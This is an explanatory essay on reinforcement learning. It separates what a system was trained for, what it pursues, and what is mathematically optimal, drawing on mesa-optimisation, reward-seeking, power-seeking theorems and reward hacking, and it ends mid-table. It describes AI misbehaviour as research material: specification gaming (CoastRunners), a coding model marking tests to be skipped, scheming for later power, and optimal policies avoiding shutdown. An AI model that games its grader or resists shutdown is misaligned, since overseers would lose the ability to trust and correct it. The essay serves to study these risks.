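# Reward as training signal and reward as goal: what AI systems are optimised for, what they optimise for, and what they are optimal for

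## What "optimised for", "optimising for" and "optimal for" each claim

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system by scoring what it does, rather than by giving it correct answers to copy. The designers let the system act, give the result a numerical score, and have an algorithm adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used these methods to build game-playing programs, and AI companies now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

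People often call a system trained with reward a reward maximiser. This can mean that a process favouring reward shaped the system, that the system now chooses its actions for the sake of reward, or that no other system would score higher. People easily confuse these claims in ordinary talk, but a training log can establish only the first.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *policy* is the part of a trained system that turns what it observes into what it does. For a maze-solving program, the observation might be a picture of the maze, and an *action* might be a step in one of four directions. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as one maze from the start to the exit or the time limit, or one coding task from the request to the finished program.

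During an episode, the training process gives a *reward* at each step, a number that may be zero until the end. The sum of these rewards is the episode's *return*. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Because mazes vary and policies can act partly at random, designers judge a policy π by its *expected return*, J(π), which is the average return it would collect over many episodes. The *grader* is whatever computes the reward. It can be a line of code that checks for the exit, a suite of software tests, a human rater, or a second model that predicts what human raters would like.

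During training, a learning algorithm uses recorded episodes and their rewards to change the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network computes. In ordinary use the parameters don't change, and often nothing computes a reward. Removing the grader after training therefore doesn't change the outputs that a frozen policy produces from given inputs, unless the reward was one of those inputs.

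### The three claims

| Claim | What it is about | What makes it true | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is *optimised for* X | Its history | A process that favoured X shaped or selected the system | Training code, the reward function, training logs |
| The system is *optimising for* X | How it works now | The system chooses actions because of their expected effect on X | An algorithm whose design is known; a test that separates X from whatever usually accompanies it; a look at the internal computation |
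| The system is *optimal for* X | A mathematical relation | No available policy scores higher on X in the stated environment | A proof, or a calculation that covers every available policy |

The claim in the last row depends on the environment and the set of policies being compared. A policy π* is optimal for expected return in a given environment if J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every policy π in the set. The same π* may not be optimal in a different environment or among a different set of policies. Several policies can also tie for optimal. If the reward is constant whatever happens, every policy is optimal, so you can't infer anything about how a policy works from its being optimal.

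One of these claims can hold where another fails. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a program that looks up its moves in a table can be optimal without weighing consequences. A chess program that searches possible continuations for winning ones is literally optimising for a win, but nobody has proved its play optimal. A policy stuck at a mediocre score after a long training run is still optimised for reward, because the claim is about what the training process favoured, not how far it got. In a maze with a single corridor, an untrained policy might reach the exit by the shortest path.

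### A bottle cap and a human being

A bottle cap is optimised for keeping water in the bottle, because somebody searched through possible stoppers for one that would do this. The cap itself is not optimising for anything, because it doesn't compare alternatives or run any computation. The example comes from Daniel Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and Abram Demski deserves much of the credit for it. Filan later said that, on the view behind the example, agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

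*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a bottle cap to distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, "if it optimizes for anything at all". Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every situation even though only one of them is an optimiser.

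We therefore can't infer a system's goal from the results it brings about. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioural objective* for the goal an observer would infer by finding a reward that the system's behaviour maximises. But everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap perfectly maximises the score "1 for doing whatever this bottle cap does, 0 otherwise". That description is true, but you can't use it to predict what the cap would do if you crushed it.

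Their definition of an optimiser is strict, perhaps too strict. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal, and that without a general and precise definition, it is hard to tell whether a given network is an optimiser. The test in the table is looser. A system meets it if it chooses actions because of their expected effect on X, whatever mechanism it uses to choose them.

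Human beings, unlike bottle caps, pursue things, but mostly not what selection favoured. Over many generations natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, so people are optimised for reproduction, in the sense in which a process without a designer can optimise. Evolutionary psychology has long drawn this distinction. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses the taste bud as its main example. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, and a liking for them helped people survive and reproduce. The liking persists where calories are abundant and harmful in excess.

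The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that if human taste aimed at fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, because selection shaped their tastes in one environment and those tastes persist in another where their consequences have reversed. The basic method for finding out what a trained policy pursues is similar. Researchers change the circumstances so that two things that went together in training no longer do, then see which one the behaviour follows.

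People's plans, like their tastes, can diverge from what evolution selected for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of people who deliberately decide not to have children, which is intelligent behaviour that serves their own objectives but scores very badly on evolution's. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, added in a companion essay that if people cared about replication directly, donating sperm or eggs would be far more mainstream. These examples show that "a process selected this system for X" doesn't entail "this system pursues X", because in at least one well-known case the premise is true and the conclusion is false. They don't prove anything about neural networks. The paper itself offers evolution as an evocative analogy that won't survive intense scrutiny, and others dispute it further.

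Mikulik asked whether trained policies are like bottle caps, like humans, or like neither. Part of the answer may depend on how varied the training tasks are, and Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of why. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. The learning algorithm has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend the budget on tuning the policy for each version separately, which splits it N ways. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a policy that does x bits of searching for itself, in whichever version it meets. The total optimisation that reaches each version is then

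(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the best choice of x grows with N. To put made-up numbers on it, let P = 100 and f(x) = x². With one version the best x is 0.5, so nearly everything goes into ready-made habits. With ten versions it is 5. With twenty or more it is 10, and building the searcher uses up the whole budget. The model rests on assumptions that its own inventors call questionable, including the assumption that the cost of building a searcher doesn't depend on N. It also bears only on whether a policy will pursue something. It has no term for what.

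### The maze with red doors

Suppose that every door a policy meets while training on a maze task happens to be red. The designers' reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but a rule that gave 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would have produced the same rewards in every training episode. More episodes of the same kind wouldn't show which of the two the designers intended, so the policy could end up pursuing red things instead of doors.

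Hubinger and colleagues use this maze to distinguish two objectives. The *training objective*, which they call the "base objective", is what the training process scores, here reaching doors. The *learned objective*, which they call the "mesa-objective", is what the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues anything. A trained system that is itself an optimiser is a "mesa-optimiser". They took "mesa" from an earlier proposal to use it as the opposite of "meta", meaning one level below instead of one level above. The programmers write down the training objective, whereas the learned objective is whatever the learning algorithm happened to find that performed well in training.

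The terms distinguish two ways a system can fail to do what its designers intend. The reward may fail to capture what the designers want, which is a problem of *outer alignment*. Or the reward may be fine but the system may learn a different objective, which is a problem of *inner alignment*. The red doors are an inner alignment problem, because nothing is wrong with a reward for reaching the door.

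Mikulik's essay, which grew out of a talk he gave in 2019, follows the maze through to the test. The policy trains on mazes whose exit door is always red. The experimenters then freeze it and move it to new mazes, where the exit doors are blue and red objects lie scattered elsewhere. He describes three things that might happen:

- The policy solves the new mazes as well as the old ones, going to the blue exit and ignoring the red objects.
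- It breaks down. Faced with unfamiliar doors and objects, it twitches or walks into walls.
- It misses the exit but competently finds the red object in every maze.

All three policies have the same training history, so "optimised for reaching doors" is equally true of each. "Optimal for reaching doors" might also have been true of all three in the training mazes, but in the test mazes it is false of the policy that walks into walls and the one that collects red objects. The successful policy and the red-seeking one can both still navigate, but they go to different places because they learned different objectives. Researchers call the red-seeking outcome *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. Later experiments produced it in small trained agents.

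The breakdown is harder to interpret, because a failure of competence is weak evidence about goals. A policy that walks into walls may never have had a goal, only a set of responses to familiar pictures, or it may have had a goal and lost the ability to recognise what it was looking for.

It is also easy to read too much into the success. A policy that goes to the blue door is evidently not seeking red things, but it could be seeking doors, exits or reward, because these still coincide in the test mazes. To tell a door-seeking policy from a reward-seeking one, you would need a maze where something else is rewarded instead of reaching the door, and the policy would need some way of knowing this. Otherwise it could only keep doing what had worked before, whatever its goal.

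Mikulik argued on general grounds that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, since "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". In a standard set-up, the policy picks each action without access to the reward signal, which the learning algorithm uses only between actions, to adjust the policy. This description is right, but the conclusion seems too strong. People pursue posthumous fame, to which nobody has direct access. Pursuing something requires some representation of it, and whether a policy represents reward depends on the policy. A language model trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, including graders, has more from which to form a concept of reward than a small maze network whose only input is pictures of mazes.

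Mikulik summarised the point as "utility ≠ reward", using "utility" loosely to mean whatever objective a system pursues. More than a year after the paper, he wrote that he was increasingly convinced it had been a mistake to call the paper's new idea "mesa-optimisation", and that he would now choose something like "learned goal-directedness", though he admitted this was a mouthful. He worried that readers would take the term to mean one very specific kind of failure, when he had meant it as a language for a general concern. He also never intended "optimiser" to imply strict maximisation, since a system that pursues the wrong goal competently but imperfectly is still a problem.

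### Whose target?

"The agent's goal is to maximise reward" is a common way to introduce reinforcement learning, and whether it is true depends on what "the agent" refers to. In textbook diagrams, the agent usually includes both the learning algorithm and the policy. When people talk about a finished product, they mean the trained policy running without the learning algorithm.

Applied to the learning algorithm, the sentence fairly describes its design. The algorithm exists to push expected return upwards, which one can check by reading the code. ("Goal" implies little here, since Hubinger and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as a plain optimisation procedure that doesn't deliberate about what to create.) Applied to the policy, the same sentence is an empirical hypothesis, and it could well be false in the maze with blue doors. There the learning algorithm's target was the door, but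 the policy's target might be anything red, so there is no single answer to what the agent's target was.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a description of a learning algorithm because the resulting policy may have other goals. The use of contraception doesn't refute a biologist's claim that natural selection favours reproductive fitness. Similarly, a researcher who describes a learning algorithm as maximising reward hasn't claimed that the resulting policy cares about reward. The simplest remedy is to say whether the target is the learning algorithm's or the policy's. Some algorithms predict reward and use that prediction to choose actions while they run, so the two targets can coincide by design. For a policy that training has shaped and nobody has inspected, the claim that they coincide needs evidence.

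### Reward optimisers and reward-seekers

A policy that pursues doors and a policy that pursues red things both pursue something other than reward. Researchers have two terms for systems that do pursue reward, and the terms have different meanings although they sound interchangeable.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who argued in 2022 that trained policies will not in general come to pursue reward, defined a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. In his everyday example, such an agent would choose to get the reward of eating pizza without eating any, rather than eat the pizza and get no reward. Because the definition is only about choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or running any internal search.

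*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a model as a *reward-seeker* to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation in testing or a monitor in deployment. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this stretches the usual meaning, which often covers only the reward signal in training. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. The same model might follow rough rules about what pleases users in casual chat, and reason about graders when it gets a coding task that resembles its training.

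Reward-seeking is in most respects a broader category than Turner's reward optimiser. A model that writes careful, honest code because it believes the grader rewards such code is a reward-seeker, even if it never has to choose between reward and the task. It might do excellent work as long as its beliefs about the grader stay the same. The category is narrower in one respect, because a reward-seeker has to represent the grader, while Turner's reward optimiser need not represent anything.

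A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets that gave points, and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking, since the program had no idea that it was in training or that a grader existed. They count it as *specification gaming*, scoring well by a route that the designers didn't intend. Whether it counts as reward-seeking under Turner's definition is less clear. The program does score points instead of finishing, at least in this game, but it may simply have learned to hit targets. We can't tell from the circling whether it would follow the points if they came from something else.

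A high score doesn't make a model a reward-seeker, and neither does cheating. The post that accompanies the paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the example of a coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests so that the test software skips them. Such a model could be cheating from narrow habit, without thinking about a grader. The post does predict that models whose cheating is sophisticated and carries over to new settings will more often be reward-seekers, but this is a claim about correlation and needs measuring. The paper's measure follows from its definition of reward-seeking. It is whether the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about its grader are changed and the task stays the same.

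Reward-seekers can also have different motives. A *terminal* reward-seeker treats the grader's approval as an end in itself. An *instrumental* one wants it for some further purpose, such as keeping the training process from modifying its goals. In an example from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, which are the only gold things around. Three models could all collect the coins for different reasons. One learns to want gold coins. Another learns to want gold things in general, which works equally well until gold cupcakes turn up and are easier to get. Only the third is a reward-seeker. It understands the training process and collects coins as part of a plan to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming.

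Højmark and colleagues include both terminal and instrumental seeking in their definition because the two look alike while a grader is present. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current reward-seeking is probably closer to terminal, with models trying to please the grader without an ulterior motive, and that there is likely no sharp line between the two kinds. This is a judgement about present models, and the definition alone can't confirm it. The difference in motive should matter most when grading stops. An instrumental seeker then has no reason to keep up the behaviour that earned approval. A terminal seeker no longer has a grader to please, though it could mistakenly believe that one is still there.

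## What theorems about optimal policies prove

Researchers can prove which policies are optimal for a given reward when the environment is simple enough to write down in full. People often read these theorems as predictions about trained AI systems, but that requires assumptions the proofs don't include.

### Markov decision processes and value iteration

Most of these theorems concern a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a table giving the probability of each next state for each current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities in the table don't depend on earlier states or actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse,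 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Averaging this value over the starting states gives J(π), which an optimal policy maximises. Even when several policies are optimal for a given reward function, each state has only one optimal value, V*(s).

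*Value iteration* computes these optimal values when you already know the whole environment. You start with a guess for every state, often 0. On each pass you replace the guess with the best total that a single action can offer, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for wherever the action leads:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVₖ(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses approach V*. Choosing the maximising action in each state then gives an optimal policy.

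Suppose a building has a hall, a landing and an exit. From the hall, an agent can wait or walk to the landing. From the landing, it can go back to the hall or leave by the exit, which ends the episode. The reward is 1 for leaving and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. After one pass of value iteration, the landing is worth 1, because leaving earns 1 at once, and the hall is still worth 0. After two passes, the hall is worth 0.5, which is the landing's value multiplied by γ. Further passes don't change these values, so the optimal policy is to walk to the landing and leave.

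### Many reward functions, one optimal policy

Now suppose that another designer rewards the same moves differently.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to landing | 0 | 2 |
| Landing back to hall | 0 | −4 |
| Landing to exit | 1 | −3 |

The optimal policy under Reward B is the same as before, even though B looks like a reward for visiting the landing and a penalty for leaving the building. Walking out earns 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5. Waiting forever earns 0, and so does pacing between the hall and the landing, because the penalty of 4 for going back, once discounted, cancels each 2 for arriving.

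Reward B uses *potential-based shaping*, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced. You give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then you add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 4 on the landing and 0 elsewhere. Over an episode, the potential added on arriving at a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, because both are discounted equally. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. A policy can't change its starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

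Designers add such bonuses to speed up learning, but they are easy to get wrong. Suppose you keep the 2 for reaching the landing and the 1 for leaving, but drop the charges. Leaving is then worth 2.5 and pacing forever about 2.67, so pacing becomes optimal. Similarly, in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues traced several known bugs of this sort to bonuses that didn't come from a potential. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

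Rescaling means multiplying every reward by the same positive number. It doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number. Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the best policy either if episodes never end, because it raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ). If episodes do end, it can change the best policy. For example, adding 2 to every entry for reward A makes waiting in the hall forever worth 4 and leaving worth only 3.5.

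Skalse and colleagues catalogued further changes to the reward function that don't affect which policies are optimal. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to 2 for one and 0 for the other, because only the average reward matters. Rewards for moves that can't happen in the environment can take any value. This limits what anyone can learn about an expert's reward function by watching the expert, because two reward functions that produce exactly the same behaviour can't be distinguished by any number of demonstrations.

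Watching a system learn may not reveal which reward it is trained on either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with suitably adjusted value estimates. For a broad class of policies, you couldn't tell the two learners apart by their behaviour.

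Rewards A and B rank every policy in the same order. Rewards that do this seem to be different ways of writing down one goal when they differ only by shaping or rescaling, but not when they differ on moves that never happen. In the maze where every door was red, a reward function could give any value to reaching a blue door without affecting which policies were optimal, but that value would matter once somebody painted a door blue.

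### What convergence theorems guarantee

Value iteration needs the full table of probabilities and rewards before it starts, whereas a learning algorithm such as Q-learning starts without the table and learns by acting. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. The standard convergence theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, the estimates approach the correct values, so picking the action with the highest estimate becomes optimal.

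The guarantee requires the algorithm to keep a separate entry for every state and action. A large neural network doesn't do this, because changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Rewards must be bounded, and the adjustments must shrink at a suitable rate. Most importantly, the learner must try every action in every state infinitely many times.

How demanding this is depends on the task. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simplified description of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple, in which the player has five actions. A learner that picks its opening move at random 40 times has less than a 0.1% chance of missing any of the five. But if the only reward requires one particular sequence of 20 moves, there are about 95 trillion sequences to try. DQN, a deep-learning version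 of Q-learning, never got out of the first room. Turner and Tadepalli point out that if an agent can't work out how to leave a room, rewards outside it can never affect what it learns.

Even where the theorem does apply, its conclusion is only that the final policy is optimal for reward. In the building, as in tic-tac-toe, a lookup table can be that policy, with two lines: "in the hall, walk" and "on the landing, leave". (AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by predicted reward, is different, because its definition settles what it pursues.)

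### The drug on the far side of the world

Turner gives an example of what convergence would mean for a person. Suppose taking cocaine would be extremely rewarding, but the cocaine is on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass its high value back, one place at a time, to wherever you are now, and the resulting policy would be to cross the world to take it. Most people don't do this, and Turner concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply to real learners because the theorems' conditions don't hold.

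Travelling is optimal only if the reward, after discounting, is worth more than staying at home. Suppose the journey takes 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99. A reward of 1,000,000 on arrival is then worth about 43 at the start. If staying at home earns 0.1 per step forever, it is worth 10, so the optimal policy is to travel. If the drug's reward is only 100,000, the trip is worth about 4 and the optimal policy is to stay at home. Turner's example still works because he stipulates an extreme reward.

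It does matter which condition fails. Value iteration never has to sample the drug, because it is given every state's reward in advance, whereas a person would have to learn about the drug from experience. In the discussion of Turner's argument, one commenter said that perfect exploration would require a person to try dropping an anvil on their head, which would kill them, and to take every addictive drug many times, which would make them addicted. The example doesn't count against the theorem, because people don't explore this thoroughly. Those who did probably would end up chasing cocaine, and the rest of us avoid this partly by not exploring. The commenter added that an agent with enough foresight to avoid the anvil could use the same foresight to avoid the drugs.

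Nobody with one life can try every action repeatedly in every state, but a program in a simulator can come much closer, because death in a video game ends only the current episode and the next one starts from the beginning. The example therefore seems better evidence about people than about systems that train on millions of episodes they can restart. How much of the environment those systems explored in training has to be checked case by case.

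### Power-seeking and what "most" means

Nick Bostrom and others had argued informally that an agent with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gain resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for Markov decision processes.

They define the power of a state as the average optimal value an agent could get from it, over a range of reward functions:

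POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The E stands for the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the current state's reward, because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

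These numbers depend on the distribution over reward functions. If you consider only a reward function that rewards the dead end and nothing else, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for results that hold whichever reward function you start with, and found them by counting relabelled versions of that function.

A simplified Pac-Man example from Turner and Tadepalli shows how the counting works. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. A reward function can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so staying alive is optimal in four cases out of six. The same is true for any three different values.

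The general theorems have the same form. Suppose relabelling states can turn the options after one action into a subset of the options after another. Then, under some further conditions, at least as many relabelled versions of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, treating shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states where the agent could settle, most relabelled reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

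It isn't true by definition that optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one route has more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

"Most" here means most relabellings, each counted once, rather than most of the reward functions that people write. A designer who wants a robot to switch off on request isn't picking a relabelling at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that avoiding bad incentives may be hard. They also acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They expect their main conclusions to hold anyway, but haven't proved this.

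If a policy were optimal in one of these environments, you could work out its behaviour from the reward function without asking what it pursues. But training a policy with a reward function doesn't guarantee that the policy is optimal for that reward in the situation we care about. A policy can score well throughout training and behave differently when somebody first tries to shut it down.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his earlier post about his own result, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that later work had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically.

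### Dropping optimality

That later work, the paper with Tadepalli, considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads to the first set, some relabelling of that setting leads to the second. If n different relabellings always do this, and never produce the same new setting twice, then settings that lead to the second set outnumber those that lead to the first by at least n to 1. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because you can swap death's value with the cherry's or with the apple's.

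The procedure doesn't have to maximise anything. It could pick an outcome at random or choose the worst one. It could also be an entire training process that takes a reward function and produces a trained policy. In that case, the theorem compares the policies that different reward functions produce, and none of those policies has to pursue reward. According to a footnote in the paper, capable algorithms don't necessarily train policies that are best understood as optimising the reward function.

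Researchers instead have to show that a given training process is retargetable, which depends on how well it explores. DQN isn't retargetable away from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, because no reward for items gets it to leave. Suppose a method that explores the nearby rooms trains a policy to stay in the first room because the key there earns more than a sword outside. If the two rewards are swapped, the method will train a policy that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that policies trained with them will therefore tend to seek power under most reward settings.

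The conclusion also depends on what you relabel. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder at once. If you relabel the values of the five opening actions, most relabellings favour one of the other four actions, so the player usually dies. If you relabel the values of later outcomes, most relabellings favour an outcome that requires survival, so the player usually climbs down. Both calculations are correct, so to predict what a real system would do, you need to know whether changing its reward directly changes which actions it takes or changes which outcomes it brings about. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargeting over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice.

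### Goals compatible with training

Training rules out some goals for a policy, because those goals would have led to different behaviour during training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the trained policy's behaviour in training was optimal. If an agent always found a coin at the end of a game level during training, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

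They then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down, and assume that nothing it visited in training is reachable from there. Rewards for the new states had no effect on training, so you can swap them without leaving the compatible set. If shutdown is optimal under one of these reward functions, you can swap its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit. Shutdown is then no longer optimal, because the agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, a state it can reach in one step and stay in forever counts as ten visits.

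If n states can take shutdown's place in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states. To turn this into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training and that the goal is a uniformly random draw from the compatible set. They list both as simplifying assumptions, along with a high γ and rewards that are never negative. Shutdown can become attractive if rewards are negative. For example, if every state has a reward of −1, the total is −1 for shutting down and as low as −10 for carrying on.

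The random draw seems the weakest of these assumptions. It makes the value of an unfamiliar state unrelated to anything the agent learned, so a new door is no more likely to be valuable than a new wall. Trained networks usually extend what they have learned to similar cases, sometimes wrongly. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as it had always done. A policy's response to its first shutdown request probably depends on which familiar situations the request resembles, and we can't work that out by counting relabellings.

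Philosophers have also examined these theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad considers how they bear on claims about the danger from AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that the idea may be of little use for prediction. In many situations no option gives clearly more power than the others, so knowing that an agent has reason to seek power doesn't tell you what it will do. The idea is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

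### When a proxy reward is safe to improve

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so the reward they use is a *proxy* for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the score on a proxy can never lower the score on the true reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. The paper doesn't assume that training finds an optimal policy, since in practice it often doesn't.

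The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms together, which the owner values more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

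That changes once the robot can act at random. Compare a policy that cleans only the attic with one that cleans the kitchen for certain and the attic 90% of the time. Their proxy scores are 1 and 0.9, but their true scores are 1 and 1.9. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The same is true over just the policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

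The definition is strict, arguably too strict by the paper's own account. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either one. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because some conceivable policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, though a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find that policy.

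## What reward does in a training update

The theorems about optimal policies don't describe how training produces a policy. The usual methods for training language models with reward are *policy gradient* methods, which make sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. REINFORCE is the simplest, and its update takes only a few lines to derive.

### From expected return to a parameter change

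Start with a task that has a single decision. A policy with parameters θ produces output y with probability π(y), and the grader gives that output the reward R(y). The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. To raise J, the algorithm moves the parameters a little in the direction in which J rises fastest, which is its gradient, ∇J. The reward for a given output doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

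∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

For text, this sum has far too many terms to compute. But the gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y)/π(y), so we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇log π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

This is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over the outputs that the policy itself produces, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling. For one sampled output and a step size α, the update is

θ ← θ + α R(y) ∇log π(y)

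An episode with many steps works the same way. Its probability is a product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. If G is the episode's return, the update is

θ ← θ + α G Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient ∇log π has one entry for each parameter and gives the direction that would make the chosen action more likely in that situation. It is computed from the network, the observation and the action, without the reward. The update multiplies this gradient by the reward, so a reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a reward of −1 moves them in the opposite direction.

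Reward is a multiplier on the change to the parameters, and it isn't normally an input to the policy. Ringer's post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares the process to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. This would eventually produce a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. A policy gradient adjusts one network instead of choosing among a hundred, but the network likewise doesn't need to receive the reward. A commenter added that designers can give the policy its reward as an input, but that common methods don't.

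Ringer then concludes that a learned goal won't be "get more reward", because the model never receives any. This argument has the same weakness as Mikulik's about direct access, since a policy might represent reward without receiving it.

### Two features that share the credit

The maze with red doors shows what the multiplier acts on. Suppose a very small policy decides whether to approach an object by looking at two features, whether it is red and whether it is a door. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The probability of approaching is

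p = σ(w_red·x_red + w_door·x_door)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Both weights start at 0, so the policy approaches everything half the time. In training, every object is a red door, so both features are always 1.

The gradient of log p with respect to each weight is (1 − p) times that weight's feature, here 0.5 × 1. If the policy approaches a door and gets a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises both weights by 0.5. Each later rewarded approach raises the two weights equally.

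| Object | Before training | After one rewarded approach | Once red doors reach 99% |
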